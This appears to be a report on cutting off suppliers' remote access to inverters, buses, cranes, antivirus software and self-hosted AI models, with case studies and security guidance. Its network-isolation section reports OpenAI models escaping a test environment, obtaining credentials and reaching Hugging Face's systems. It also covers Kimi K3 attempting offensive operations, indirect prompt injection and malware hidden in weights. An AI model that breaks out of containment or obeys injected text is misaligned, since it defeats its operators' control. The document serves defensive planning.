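NotPetya shows the risks of installing updates too quickly and too slowly. It entered companies through an M.E.Doc update, then spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier, in March 2017. A company that installed M.E.Doc's updates slowly and Microsoft's quickly would have been safer on both counts, although NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords. But it is hard to know which updates are urgent, since an attacker can call a malicious release a hotfix.

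Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to programmers, has by default waited three days before proposing an ordinary new version. It doesn't apply the wait to fixes for flaws listed in GitHub's public database. An isolated operator could adopt a similar rule, skipping its own delay only when someone other than the supplier has confirmed both the flaw and the version that fixes it.

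## Solar inverters, buses and cranes with remote access by foreign makers

Makers of solar inverters, electric buses and port cranes often keep a remote connection to the machines they have sold, which lets them update software and diagnose faults. Some governments and operators have cut that connection and kept the machines, while others have shut the maker out of the market.

### Inverters that stopped working

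A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. China supplies 61% of the inverters that Europe imports, according to DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026).

In November 2024, some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. They contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese maker that also supplies the American brand Sol-Ark. The motive seems to have been commercial. A statement by the competing suppliers EG4 Electronics (2024) and Luxpowertek said the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and suggested that it had not supplied the disabled units.

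Deye denied having controlled the inverters remotely. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* described a wider shutdown but added that inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. If that is right, cutting the connection would have prevented the shutdown whether Deye sent a command or the inverters ran an online check of where they were allowed to operate.

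Outsiders might also have used Deye's connection. In 2024 the security company Bitdefender found flaws in the online platforms through which Deye and another Chinese firm, Solarman, manage solar plants. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* estimated that 195 gigawatts (GW) of capacity was at risk, a fifth of the world's solar output. One expert told DW that controlling about 10 GW would be enough to seriously disrupt Europe's grid. Others thought a regional failure more likely than a continent-wide blackout, and nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

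### The undocumented radios

Electricity companies usually put a firewall between their inverters and the internet. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* cited two unnamed people who said US experts had found communication devices in some Chinese inverters that were not listed in the product documents. One of them said such devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular radio could connect directly to a mobile network, bypassing the firewall.

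Reuters named no manufacturer and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. pv magazine India could not verify the claims (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). The security specialist Schneier (2025) called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. The radios may also have an innocent explanation, since a maker may use one circuit board in several products and leave a radio on it that only some customers pay for. But an operator can't close the channel if it doesn't know about the radio, whatever the reason for it.

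### How Lithuania cut the makers' access

Lithuania considered banning Chinese equipment from its solar and wind farms altogether. It dropped the idea, according to pv Europe, which notes that low prices had made the equipment popular. In November 2024, parliament instead voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to restrict who may control the equipment (The Baltic Times' *Lithuanian MPs block Chinese cos from solar, wind farm control systems* gives the count).

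The new Article 73-3 of Lithuania's Electricity Law covers solar plants, wind farms and batteries with a capacity above 100 kilowatts (kW). It applies to companies from countries that Lithuania's national security strategy lists as threats, including China. According to ESMC's *Lithuanian parliament bans remote access of companies from China*, these companies must not have access that would let them change a plant's output or switch it on or off. ESMC represents European solar manufacturers, which compete with Chinese ones and had campaigned on the issue.

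The law requires operators of a whole class of power plants to isolate the inverter maker's remote-access channel, but they may still buy and install Chinese inverters. Lithuania can enforce this duty against operators, whereas it mostly can't reach a manufacturer in China. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the law applies only to remote access by the maker for updates, maintenance or new settings "without involving a third party". An operator could therefore comply by blocking its inverters' connection to the maker's servers, running the plant from its own controller and paying a Lithuanian contractor to install updates.

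Grid operators enforce the law, which bars them from connecting plants that do not comply. It applied to new plants from 1 May 2025 and to existing ones from 1 May 2026 (pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices*, 2024). Since the second date, grid operators have also been able to disconnect plants that do not comply (*Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures*, 2026). A decision by the energy regulator, VERT, requiring audits of plants above 100 kW took effect in spring 2026 (kl.lt's *Kaip vyksta saulės elektrinių auditai?*). In June, the Lithuanian government's draft bill *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026) proposed amending Article 73-3, barely a month after the article had come fully into force.

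Lithuania has avoided an expensive replacement programme. The energy ministry told LRT (2024) that the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the threshold, some of them with Chinese control systems, and that none would have to scrap equipment. It is less clear whether the law has made the grid safer, because nobody is known to have tried the attack it is meant to prevent. The law leaves three gaps. A contractor who installs the maker's update by hand still cannot tell what is in it. An undocumented radio would bypass the operator's controls. And the threshold exempts rooftop systems on houses. A million homes with 10 kW each would have 10 GW in total, which the expert quoted by DW thought was enough to disrupt Europe's grid.

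Lowering the threshold would not solve the last problem by itself. An operator can put a firewall or controller between the separate components of a large plant, but a home inverter has everything in one box. An expert quoted by PV Tech found it hard to see how anyone could add protections inside that box, and the article suggests that governments might end up ordering replacements for small systems. Giving such an order to 100,000 households would be politically difficult.

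### The American ban on inverters that can communicate

The United States chose to exclude foreign-made inverters. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added them to its Covered List, which stops new models from getting the approval they need for sale. The ban applies regardless of the producer's nationality, so it covers German inverters as well as Chinese ones. The government's reasons were partly economic, because it wants a domestic supply chain. It also warned that foreign firms could use remote connections to turn inverters off or extract data, and that hackers could exploit them.

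Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) narrowed the ban to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and contain, or can accept, a part for wired or wireless remote communication. It left out off-grid inverters, reasoning that a fault in one has only local effects. The Covered List entry still bans inverters based on where they are made, but a foreign maker can sell a new grid-connected inverter if it has no means of communicating and no slot for adding one.

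DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) points out that models that already had approval stay on sale and in use. The FCC also waived its rules so that their makers can keep sending software updates that protect consumers. A Lithuanian solar farm may buy a new Chinese inverter but must cut the maker's access to it, whereas the American ban stops a solar farm from buying new models but doesn't restrict the maker's access to its existing inverters. For the next few years, the Lithuanian law will address more of the risk, because most of the inverters that a hostile state could switch off are already installed.

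In April 2026 the European Commission moved to cut funding for solar projects it considers insecure, according to Sadot in *What solar asset owners need to know about cybersecurity and NIS2 compliance*. European buyers have alternatives. An analyst told S&P Global that Europe needs about 60 GW of inverters a year and has factories for about 100 GW, of which more than 50 GW could serve European customers. *The Dragon in the Grid* (Hobhouse, 2026) makes a wider case for reducing China's role, because Europe depends on China for equipment as well as the software inside it. Cutting remote access would not stop a supplier from refusing to deliver spare parts.

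### The bus in the mine

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, wanted to know what the makers of its electric buses could do to them. In 2025 it had experts take two buses into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter published the results in October 2025. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. The connection gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The experts found no way to drive the bus remotely, and its cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

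The Chinese and Dutch buses in the test differed in age as well as country of origin, so origin alone may not explain the different results. Manufacturers have been adding remote updates to new vehicles of every brand, so a new VDL bus might have done worse than a three-year-old one. Movia, which runs public transport around Copenhagen and also uses Yutong buses, said the problem affected any vehicle with this kind of electronics.

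Yutong replied that it obeyed the law wherever it operated. It said it stored encrypted data from its European vehicles in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, used the data only for maintenance and improvement, and let nobody view it without the customer's permission. These safeguards address concerns about spying, but not Ruter's main finding that Yutong could disable a bus.

Ruter kept the buses in service. Because all outside communication passed through one point, staff could take a bus offline by removing the SIM card, and it would still drive. Ruter also planned stricter security terms in future contracts, a firewall under its own control, and a delay on incoming signals so that it could examine an update before the bus received it. Ruter would still need someone able to analyze the update during that delay.

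### Modems on port cranes

ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, built about 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports. In September 2024, two committees of the House of Representatives published an investigation into the cranes. The committees reported that some cranes had cellular modems the ports had not requested in their contracts, and that some of these modems were connected to the cranes' working parts. ZPMC had also pressed ports for remote access. Many contracts did not prohibit ZPMC from modifying equipment before delivery, including control systems that Western firms had made and shipped to China for ZPMC to install.

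When the press first reported the modems in March 2024, ZPMC said its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port. The American port authorities' association said it knew of no breach involving a crane. Modems are useful for monitoring wear and diagnosing faults. The committees showed that some ports had not known what equipment was on their cranes, but did not show that anyone had used the modems for sabotage or spying.

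The US government again left the installed machines in place. New cranes cost many millions of dollars each, and few companies outside China make them. In 2024 the US Coast Guard issued security directives that require operators of Chinese cranes to manage the cyber risk, but it keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether ports must remove the modems or only monitor them.

### The American car rule and the Czech warning

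The United States went further with cars. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans the import and sale of connected cars that contain certain software or hardware from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban covers the systems that connect a car to the outside and those that drive it without a human. It starts with model year 2027, which is already on sale. The hardware ban covers only the connection systems and mostly starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars at all, even if they build them in America. The rule exempts vehicles heavier than about 4.5 tonnes, so it does not cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested.

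Two exceptions matter for AI. Software that a Chinese company finished before 17 March 2026 remains legal if no company linked to China or Russia maintains or changes it afterwards. Although the rule excludes suppliers, this exception follows the logic of isolation, because it accepts a Chinese program once the supplier can no longer modify it. The rule also exempts most open-source software, though a model released only as weights might not qualify. Neither exception addresses a trigger the supplier built in before the cut-off date.

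In September 2025 the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning about products that send data to China or allow remote administration from there, and rated the threat as high. The warning does not ban these products. Organisations under the country's cybersecurity law, including operators of critical infrastructure, must cover the threat in their risk assessments and take suitable measures, but they can choose whether to cut the connection, replace the product or justify some other safeguard. NÚKIB's examples ranged from cameras and solar inverters to electric cars and large language models, so a Czech electricity company that uses a Chinese model hosted in China already has to account for the threat.

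This approach suits a country with too many kinds of connected product to write a rule for each. Its weakness is that it depends on the operator knowing what connections a product has, and the American ports did not know this.

### What taking a device apart can show

Inspection can prove that a capability exists, but it provides much less evidence of its purpose. Ruter established that Yutong had a path to the battery controls, and another laboratory could repeat the test, so nobody needs to trust Yutong or the Norwegian government to accept the finding. But a connection for repairs can use the same modem, login and commands as a connection for sabotage. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence, internal documents or the supplier's past conduct. In the Deye case, the messages on the screens provided more evidence of the motive than the circuit boards could have.

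A search that finds nothing proves even less. Suppose a supplier hides a radio in 1% of its inverters, and an inspector opens 100 chosen at random and always recognises the radio. The chance of missing it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To reduce that to 5%, the inspector would have to open 299. If the supplier puts the radio only in units bound for one customer, an inspector who samples other customers' units will never find it. Ruter's result also applies only to one bus and the software it was running that week.

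An operator can rely less on the search by monitoring for unexpected radio signals, keeping equipment in a room that blocks them, or putting another company's controls between the machine and anything important, as Germany is doing with the management software for Huawei's base stations. A shielded room is more practical for a server than for a bus or rooftop inverter. The weights of a self-hosted AI model are a file and contain no radio, so any hidden path out must run through the equipment and software around them.

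## How an AI model is run on site without a supplier connection

A file of model weights cannot open a network connection, but the programs and machines around it often download updates or send fault reports. An operator that isolates a self-hosted model spends most of its effort on these connections.

| Part | Connections it may make or accept | What the operator does about them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | None | Checks that it is still the file that staff tested |
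| Program that runs the model | Usage statistics, automatic downloads, questions from other machines | Turns off the first two and limits who can send questions |
| Software packages | Anything their authors wrote in | Installs them only from an internal, approved copy |
| Operating system | Updates, crash reports, clock and address lookups | Points it at the operator's own servers |
| Drivers and built-in server software | Updates, remote administration through a separate network port | Puts the port on its own closed network, or unplugs it |
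| Application | Web searches, outside documents, other companies' models | Removes every tool the job doesn't need |

vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, sends its developers anonymous usage statistics unless the user turns this off. The developers document this openly. But an operator that worried only about its Chinese weights could overlook a telemetry channel that has nothing to do with China.

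Three official, non-binding guides cover most of the work. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is the starting point. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for organisations that run AI developed by others on their own premises or in a private cloud. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's cyber agency (NCSC-NZ) published in March 2026, covers AI supply chains. Australia led that guide and the NSA co-signed it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine agencies from seven countries, covers AI that works alongside physical equipment. European operators have reason to be wary of the NSA, which once tampered with Cisco's routers, but its advice consists mostly of checks that operators can carry out themselves.

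### Bringing the weights in

The hypothetical electricity operator starts with a computer that is connected to the internet but not to the operator's other systems. Staff use it to download the weights and compute their hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file changes. They then compare this hash with the one the developer published. Getting the published hash from a different site is safer, because an attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash displayed next to it. NCSC-NZ warns that a matching hash does not reveal changes made before publication.

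Next, staff check the file format. Some older formats can store instructions alongside the weights, and the computer runs them when it opens the file, so loading a model can install malware. Researchers found in 2025 that such files were still getting past the security checks of popular sharing sites. Weight-only formats such as safetensors hold numbers and their labels, with no instructions to run. NCSC-NZ says these formats rarely have significant drawbacks, so the operator can refuse all others. The operator should also refuse any scripts that come with the weights unless a programmer has read them.

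An attacker can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, where antivirus software seldom looks. Another program would have to extract and assemble the pieces, so they are much less dangerous if the rest of the software is clean. Compressing the weights or training them further can break up the hidden code, but often makes the model perform somewhat worse. Many users compress large models anyway, to fit them on fewer machines. The operator then has to compute a new hash, because the published one no longer matches.

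Staff separately vet the program that runs the model. Several major AI libraries have had critical flaws, some of which let attackers run their own code. The operator needs a list of every component and its version, a malware scan, and an internal server from which the isolated machines install approved copies. An operator with these measures could have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, as long as nobody updated the internal copies during the few hours the releases were online. The NSA also recommends running the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, so that a flaw in one program does not expose the whole machine.

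### Testing on a disconnected copy

The NSA advises against immediately running a new model in an organisation's working environment. The electricity operator therefore first builds a copy of the planned system in a room with no internet access and feeds it last year's fault reports, with customers' details removed. Staff can then compare how the model ranked the reports with what the repair crews found. This should expose ordinary mistakes, though probably not a hidden trigger.

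Staff can also use the test room to find channels by recording every connection that the software tries and fails to make. Each failed attempt reveals a destination that the documentation may not list. The recording should run for weeks and continue after the system goes live, since the SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks.

CISA and its partners suggest testing first in simple simulations, which are quick to repeat, and then on realistic equipment that is not in service. Old reports and a spare server may be enough to test an assistant that only ranks reports, but one that sends switching commands needs to be tested on real switches that no customer depends on.

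### Closing the network

The firewall around the live system blocks every connection by default, in both directions. The operator then allows the few that the system needs, such as those to the fault-report system and the engineers' screens. Minor services are easy to forget. A firewall that blocks web traffic may still let the server look up internet addresses, and malware can hide outgoing data in those lookups. An isolated server therefore needs an internal source for addresses and the time.

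The operator should also test whether its isolation works. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated. The company had reduced the models' safeguards. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test, because the models had been told to find complex paths through a computer system and nobody had reliably enforced any limits.

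British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. An assistant that sorts fault reports is not instructed to attempt them, but an attacker might insert such instructions into its input. The barrier therefore has to withstand the model as well as its supplier, which becomes harder as models get better at hacking.

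A data diode is stronger than a firewall. It is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, for example a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI never has standing access to the controls. If the electricity operator used a diode for this, the model would receive readings from substations but could send nothing back. Nobody could remove that limit by changing a permission, because it is physical. The riskier version of the assistant would not work with a diode, because its switching commands have to travel the other way.

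### Updates and the way back

A second diode can carry updates into the isolated network. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact, so staff have to check the hash on the receiving side. The transfer is manageable even for a huge model such as Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A one-gigabit-per-second link would carry them in about three hours.

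An operator that can't justify a diode can use a transfer computer and a removable drive. One employee fetches the update and scans it, and a second checks the hash and approves it. Both methods give the operator control over when a file enters and a record of who let it in, but neither makes the contents safe, as the Stuxnet attack on Natanz showed.

The NSA recommends a full evaluation of every new model version before it goes into service. The electricity operator can then run the old and new versions on the same reports for a few weeks, showing engineers only the old version's answers. Staff review the cases where the two disagree. If the results are good, one district switches first and the others follow.

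Going back to an earlier version of the model is difficult because the old weights may not load in a newer serving program and the model's instructions may have changed. The operator therefore needs to archive the weights, software and settings together as one tested set. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of the versions that staff have approved. The operator also needs a way to work without the model. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, so the dispatchers should still practise sorting faults by hand.

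### Who administers the system and keeps the logs

Only the operator's own staff should hold administrator accounts. The NSA advises two-person control over access to the weights, so nobody can replace them alone. If an outside technician has to help, the operator can open an account for that visit, supervise the work and close the account afterwards.

The logs should record what went into the model, what came out and who changed its settings. The NSA recommends storing them where nobody can alter them. The model's actions should appear under a separate identity so that an investigator can tell whether an engineer or the model sent a command. The logs need as much protection as the network diagrams, because a year of fault reports with the model's comments would show an attacker which substations are weakest.

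### Paths that stay open

Even without a supplier connection, the model still reads documents, and it may treat text in a fault report or manual as an instruction, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. The operator can filter incoming text and control who may edit the manuals, but a model that reads reports from the public will always read some text written by strangers.

The tools connected to a model determine how much harm a bad answer can do. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Written limits help, but removing the tool is safer where that is possible. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. They expect operators to use such models mainly in office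 systems, on data exported from the control network.

Outside code still enters the system through its software dependencies, because the system needs security fixes. AI processors add their own drivers and firmware. NCSC-NZ advises operators to accept only signed versions and to keep management connections on a separate network. Neither measure would expose a flaw in a version the manufacturer had signed.

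Maintenance staff can carry files in or out, by accident or on purpose. They can also bypass the system, for example by pasting an incident into a public chatbot to troubleshoot it. Thapa and colleagues call such unapproved use of AI at work "shadow AI". If the isolated assistant is slow or gives poor answers, more engineers will be tempted to do this, and the operator could lose more data through engineers' browsers than through the channel it closed.

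Operators can also acquire AI in equipment they bought for other reasons. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise buyers to ask whether the product can work without the vendor's cloud and whether the operator can turn the AI features off. An operator that isolates its Chinese model but doesn't ask these questions may still have a second, connected model in other equipment.

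### Where the official advice fits open weights badly

All three guides expect the operator to get help from a supplier. The NSA tells operators to require the developer's threat model, a description of how attackers might target the system. CISA and its partners want vendors to warn customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice. An operator that downloaded free weights has no contract that lets it demand either, so someone on its staff has to follow public reports of problems with the model, using a computer outside the isolated network.

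The NSA also devotes much of its advice to keeping weights secret, because developers spend heavily to produce them. An operator using a model that anyone can download has little reason to hide the weights, but it does need to make sure that nobody swaps the file. If the operator trains the model further on its own records, it also needs to keep the new weights secret. CISA and its partners warn that a model may retain the data used to train or update it, so the modified file could reveal how the grid behaves.

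None of the three guides excludes suppliers by nationality. CISA and its partners only remind operators that foreign companies may have to obey their own governments. An electricity operator could follow all three guides and run a Chinese model, although laws might forbid it.

### Cost, staff and lost capability

The guides give no prices, but the hardware for a large model is clearly expensive. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would almost fill eight processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each, leaving little room for the text it is working on. The operator would need a second set of processors to test updates or keep working after a breakdown. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at eight bits each, needs 30 gigabytes and fits on one such processor. It may well be good enough to sort fault reports, but only a test on the operator's own records can confirm this.

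Staffing may be the bigger obstacle. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes about five people, and more to cover leave and sickness. Two-person control at all hours would need at least ten. A regional operator would probably restrict changes to office hours and let the night shift only switch the assistant off. The operator would still need people who understand the model, its software and the grid. Several small operators could share a team that tests models and distributes approved versions, but an attacker who compromised that team would reach all of them.

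CISA and its partners advise operators to ask first whether they need AI. In their fictional example, a company that wants to predict generator failures sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Targets like these would let an electricity operator compare the benefit of AI with the cost of isolating it, and sometimes an older, simpler program will be the better choice.

An operator that chooses open weights also gives up some capability. In July 2026 the British and American testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. In one test, taking over a simulated company network required 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had disabled the closed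 models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results. Sorting fault reports is much easier than breaking into a network, so the gap there is probably smaller.

Isolation also means that the model cannot look up a new equipment bulletin unless someone brings it in, and its knowledge goes out of date. Nobody at the developer will notice a fault and correct it overnight.

### Deployments so far

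European Union researchers run Chinese models in roughly this way. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reported in October that two EU bodies had confirmed to Politico that they were testing Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or licences. It is studying the models' abilities, weaknesses and risks alongside those of American and European systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models.

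These tests show that an outside body can examine the models without the developers' cooperation, which British inspectors never managed with Huawei. The tests are weaker evidence about critical infrastructure. The Commission doesn't plan to use the models in its daily work, and one official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's study. A research centre can also switch a model off when the study ends, whereas an electricity operator has to maintain its model for years.

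The two bodies are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy, finance and health organisations can try AI tools on mock networks. This could spare a small operator the cost of its own test room, though the operator would still have to test the model on its own records.

Chinese open models are also used outside the laboratory. Stanciuc cites a Politico report that a large German technology company dropped the French developer Mistral for Chinese models. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, a personal newsletter, says that Chinese models run on French government computers and that European companies distribute them while marketing themselves as a sovereign alternative. Mistral itself offers GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. None of this shows how well the users have isolated the models.

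Operators can also buy a closed model that runs on site. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install in their own buildings with no connection to Google or the internet. Mistral sells models that businesses can run on their own computers. A buyer gets support and perhaps a stronger model than the best open one, but depends on the supplier for new versions. The buyer should also check whether the licence expires on a fixed date, because expiry can stop the software even without a connection. An air gap would not protect the operator from a supplier that refused to renew the licence.

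### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. This included foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American companies.

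The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the department had apparently heard from another company about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, which attackers might have used to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. Anthropic disputed the concerns. The White House had just announced a voluntary process for testing advanced models, and the department acted before that process could start. Some people suspected a link to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, but allies of the administration denied one.

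The European Commission said measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

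A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable resumed on 1 July after a 19-day break, with tighter guardrails. Fable was still new in June, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task.

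If the electricity operator had used Fable to sort its fault reports, its dispatchers would have had to sort them by hand from that Friday until 1 July, when the model returned with tighter guardrails. The guardrails might not have affected this task, but the operator would have had to test the model again to find out. With open weights on its own servers, the operator would have had the same model throughout.

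A hosted service cannot offer that protection, because a supplier can contractually promise compensation, notice of changes and spare data centres, but not that it will disobey its government. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that existing continuity plans had not covered this case, because they prepared for a supplier that fails and Anthropic had not failed. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, advises companies to plan for losing a model and to consider building in alternatives, while admitting that this may be costly and inefficient. A second hosted model from another American supplier would have been enough in June, since the order named only Anthropic's models, but it would not help a European operator if the US government restricted the whole industry.

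A model run on site can also go down. If a server failed and there was no spare, the assistant could easily be unavailable for 19 days, and an export order could make a replacement hard to buy. An operator that worries mainly about the supplier withdrawing service could use a hosted model every day and keep a tested open model on site as a standby. This would preserve most of the capability and require less staffing. But the hosted supplier would still see every fault report, and the standby would work only if somebody ran it regularly and kept its manuals up to date.

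## Isolation plans that US authorities and courts have judged

A government may not accept an operator's judgment that it has shut its supplier out. US authorities have had to decide this about three suppliers that said they could not control their own products, or could be prevented from doing so: the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

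### Kaspersky's antivirus software

Antivirus software is very hard to isolate because it depends on the channels that isolation closes. It constantly downloads descriptions of new malware and sends suspicious files back to its maker for analysis. It also runs with the highest privileges, so that it can read and delete any file.

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and start removing them after 90 days. It argued that the Russian government could exploit the software's access with or without the company's help, because Russian law let intelligence agencies compel assistance and intercept traffic on Russian networks. The department published no proof that Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence.

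A few weeks later, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find secret National Security Agency files on an employee's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping anyone. It said its program had uploaded an archive after detecting what looked like malware, and that the company deleted the archive after an analyst saw its contents. Even by Kaspersky's account, ordinary telemetry had sent secret US files to a Russian company.

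Kaspersky offered to let outside experts review its source code and updates. In 2018 it began moving the processing of many foreign customers' data to Zurich, and said it would compile its software there under independent supervision. It already sold large customers a version that ran in their own data centres and sent nothing back to Kaspersky. But much of its engineering remained in Russia, where the government could still give orders to the company's staff.

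Congress turned the removal order into a statutory ban in December 2017. Kaspersky sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it in November 2018. The judges held that Congress had acted to protect federal systems, not to punish the company, and so did not have to prove wrongdoing. They did not decide whether code review and a Swiss data centre would have made the software safe.

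In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to private customers. Kaspersky had proposed that a trusted third party check the data leaving customers' machines and the updates arriving on them. The department concluded that only a complete prohibition would address the risk, given Russia's offensive cyber capabilities and its power to influence or direct the company. It warned that Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold essential updates. Kaspersky complained that the decision rested on geopolitics and theoretical concerns rather than an evaluation of its products. That was largely true, but an evaluation would not have resolved the department's concern about orders Moscow might give later. The third party would also have had to approve constant updates quickly enough for them to be useful against new malware.

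From 29 September 2024, the US government barred Kaspersky from sending updates to American customers. People who kept the program faced no penalty, so the rule in effect closed the update channel on installed copies. An antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates, but a self-hosted AI model would keep working.

Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky used the update channel to remove its program from many American computers and install UltraAV, a product from another company, Pango. The change affected about a million customers. Kaspersky had announced the transfer by email and said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection, but many users said they had never agreed to the new program. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said the episode showed how much control Kaspersky had over its customers' machines. Kaspersky's motive appears to have been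 harmless, but the same channel could have delivered harmful software.

### Oracle's proposed control of TikTok

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, offered much stricter isolation than Kaspersky. In August 2022, during negotiations with the committee of US officials that reviews foreign investments, it submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages. A separate American subsidiary, with directors approved by the US government, would manage US users' data. The American software company Oracle would store the data, inspect TikTok's source code, compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. The government could order the service to stop if TikTok broke the agreement. TikTok voluntarily began carrying out much of the plan and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

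The draft would have put the update channel and telemetry largely under Oracle's control. Even so, the government told ByteDance in March 2023 that it would have to sell the app. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025.

The Justice Department explained in court why officials had thought the agreement unworkable. ByteDance's engineers in China would still write much of the code, and Oracle estimated that a first review of its roughly two billion lines would take three years. The agreement also allowed some data to keep flowing to China. Above all, officials did not trust ByteDance to comply, and did not think they or Oracle could monitor it closely enough to catch a violation. ByteDance had damaged its case in December 2022 by admitting that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists while looking for the source of a leak.

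TikTok replied that officials had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with the draft. It also said the government had misunderstood the app, because the system that recommended videos to Americans already ran in Oracle's cloud. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024. Its three judges treated the proposed agreement as a serious alternative, but accepted the executive's judgement that nobody could adequately verify compliance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It relied only on the risk that China could obtain data about TikTok's 170 million American users, and held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive solution. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, writing that,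 from what he could see in the record, officials had been right to find the alternatives inadequate.

Both courts found enough support for the government's prediction that Oracle's controls might fail, but neither found that the controls would have failed. They left the choice to Congress and the executive.

President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while ByteDance looked for buyers. On 22 January 2026 the parties completed a settlement that kept much of the old plan. A new joint venture controls American users' data and the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance and retrains on American data. Oracle stores the data and reviews the code. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%.

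The change in shareholders did not make the two billion lines of code easier to inspect, so if Oracle could not inspect them in 2024, the same problem remains. The settlement's main advantage is that the people responsible for the barrier no longer work for the supplier it is meant to keep out, so they have less reason to hide a violation. But the joint venture still depends on an algorithm that ByteDance built.

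### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

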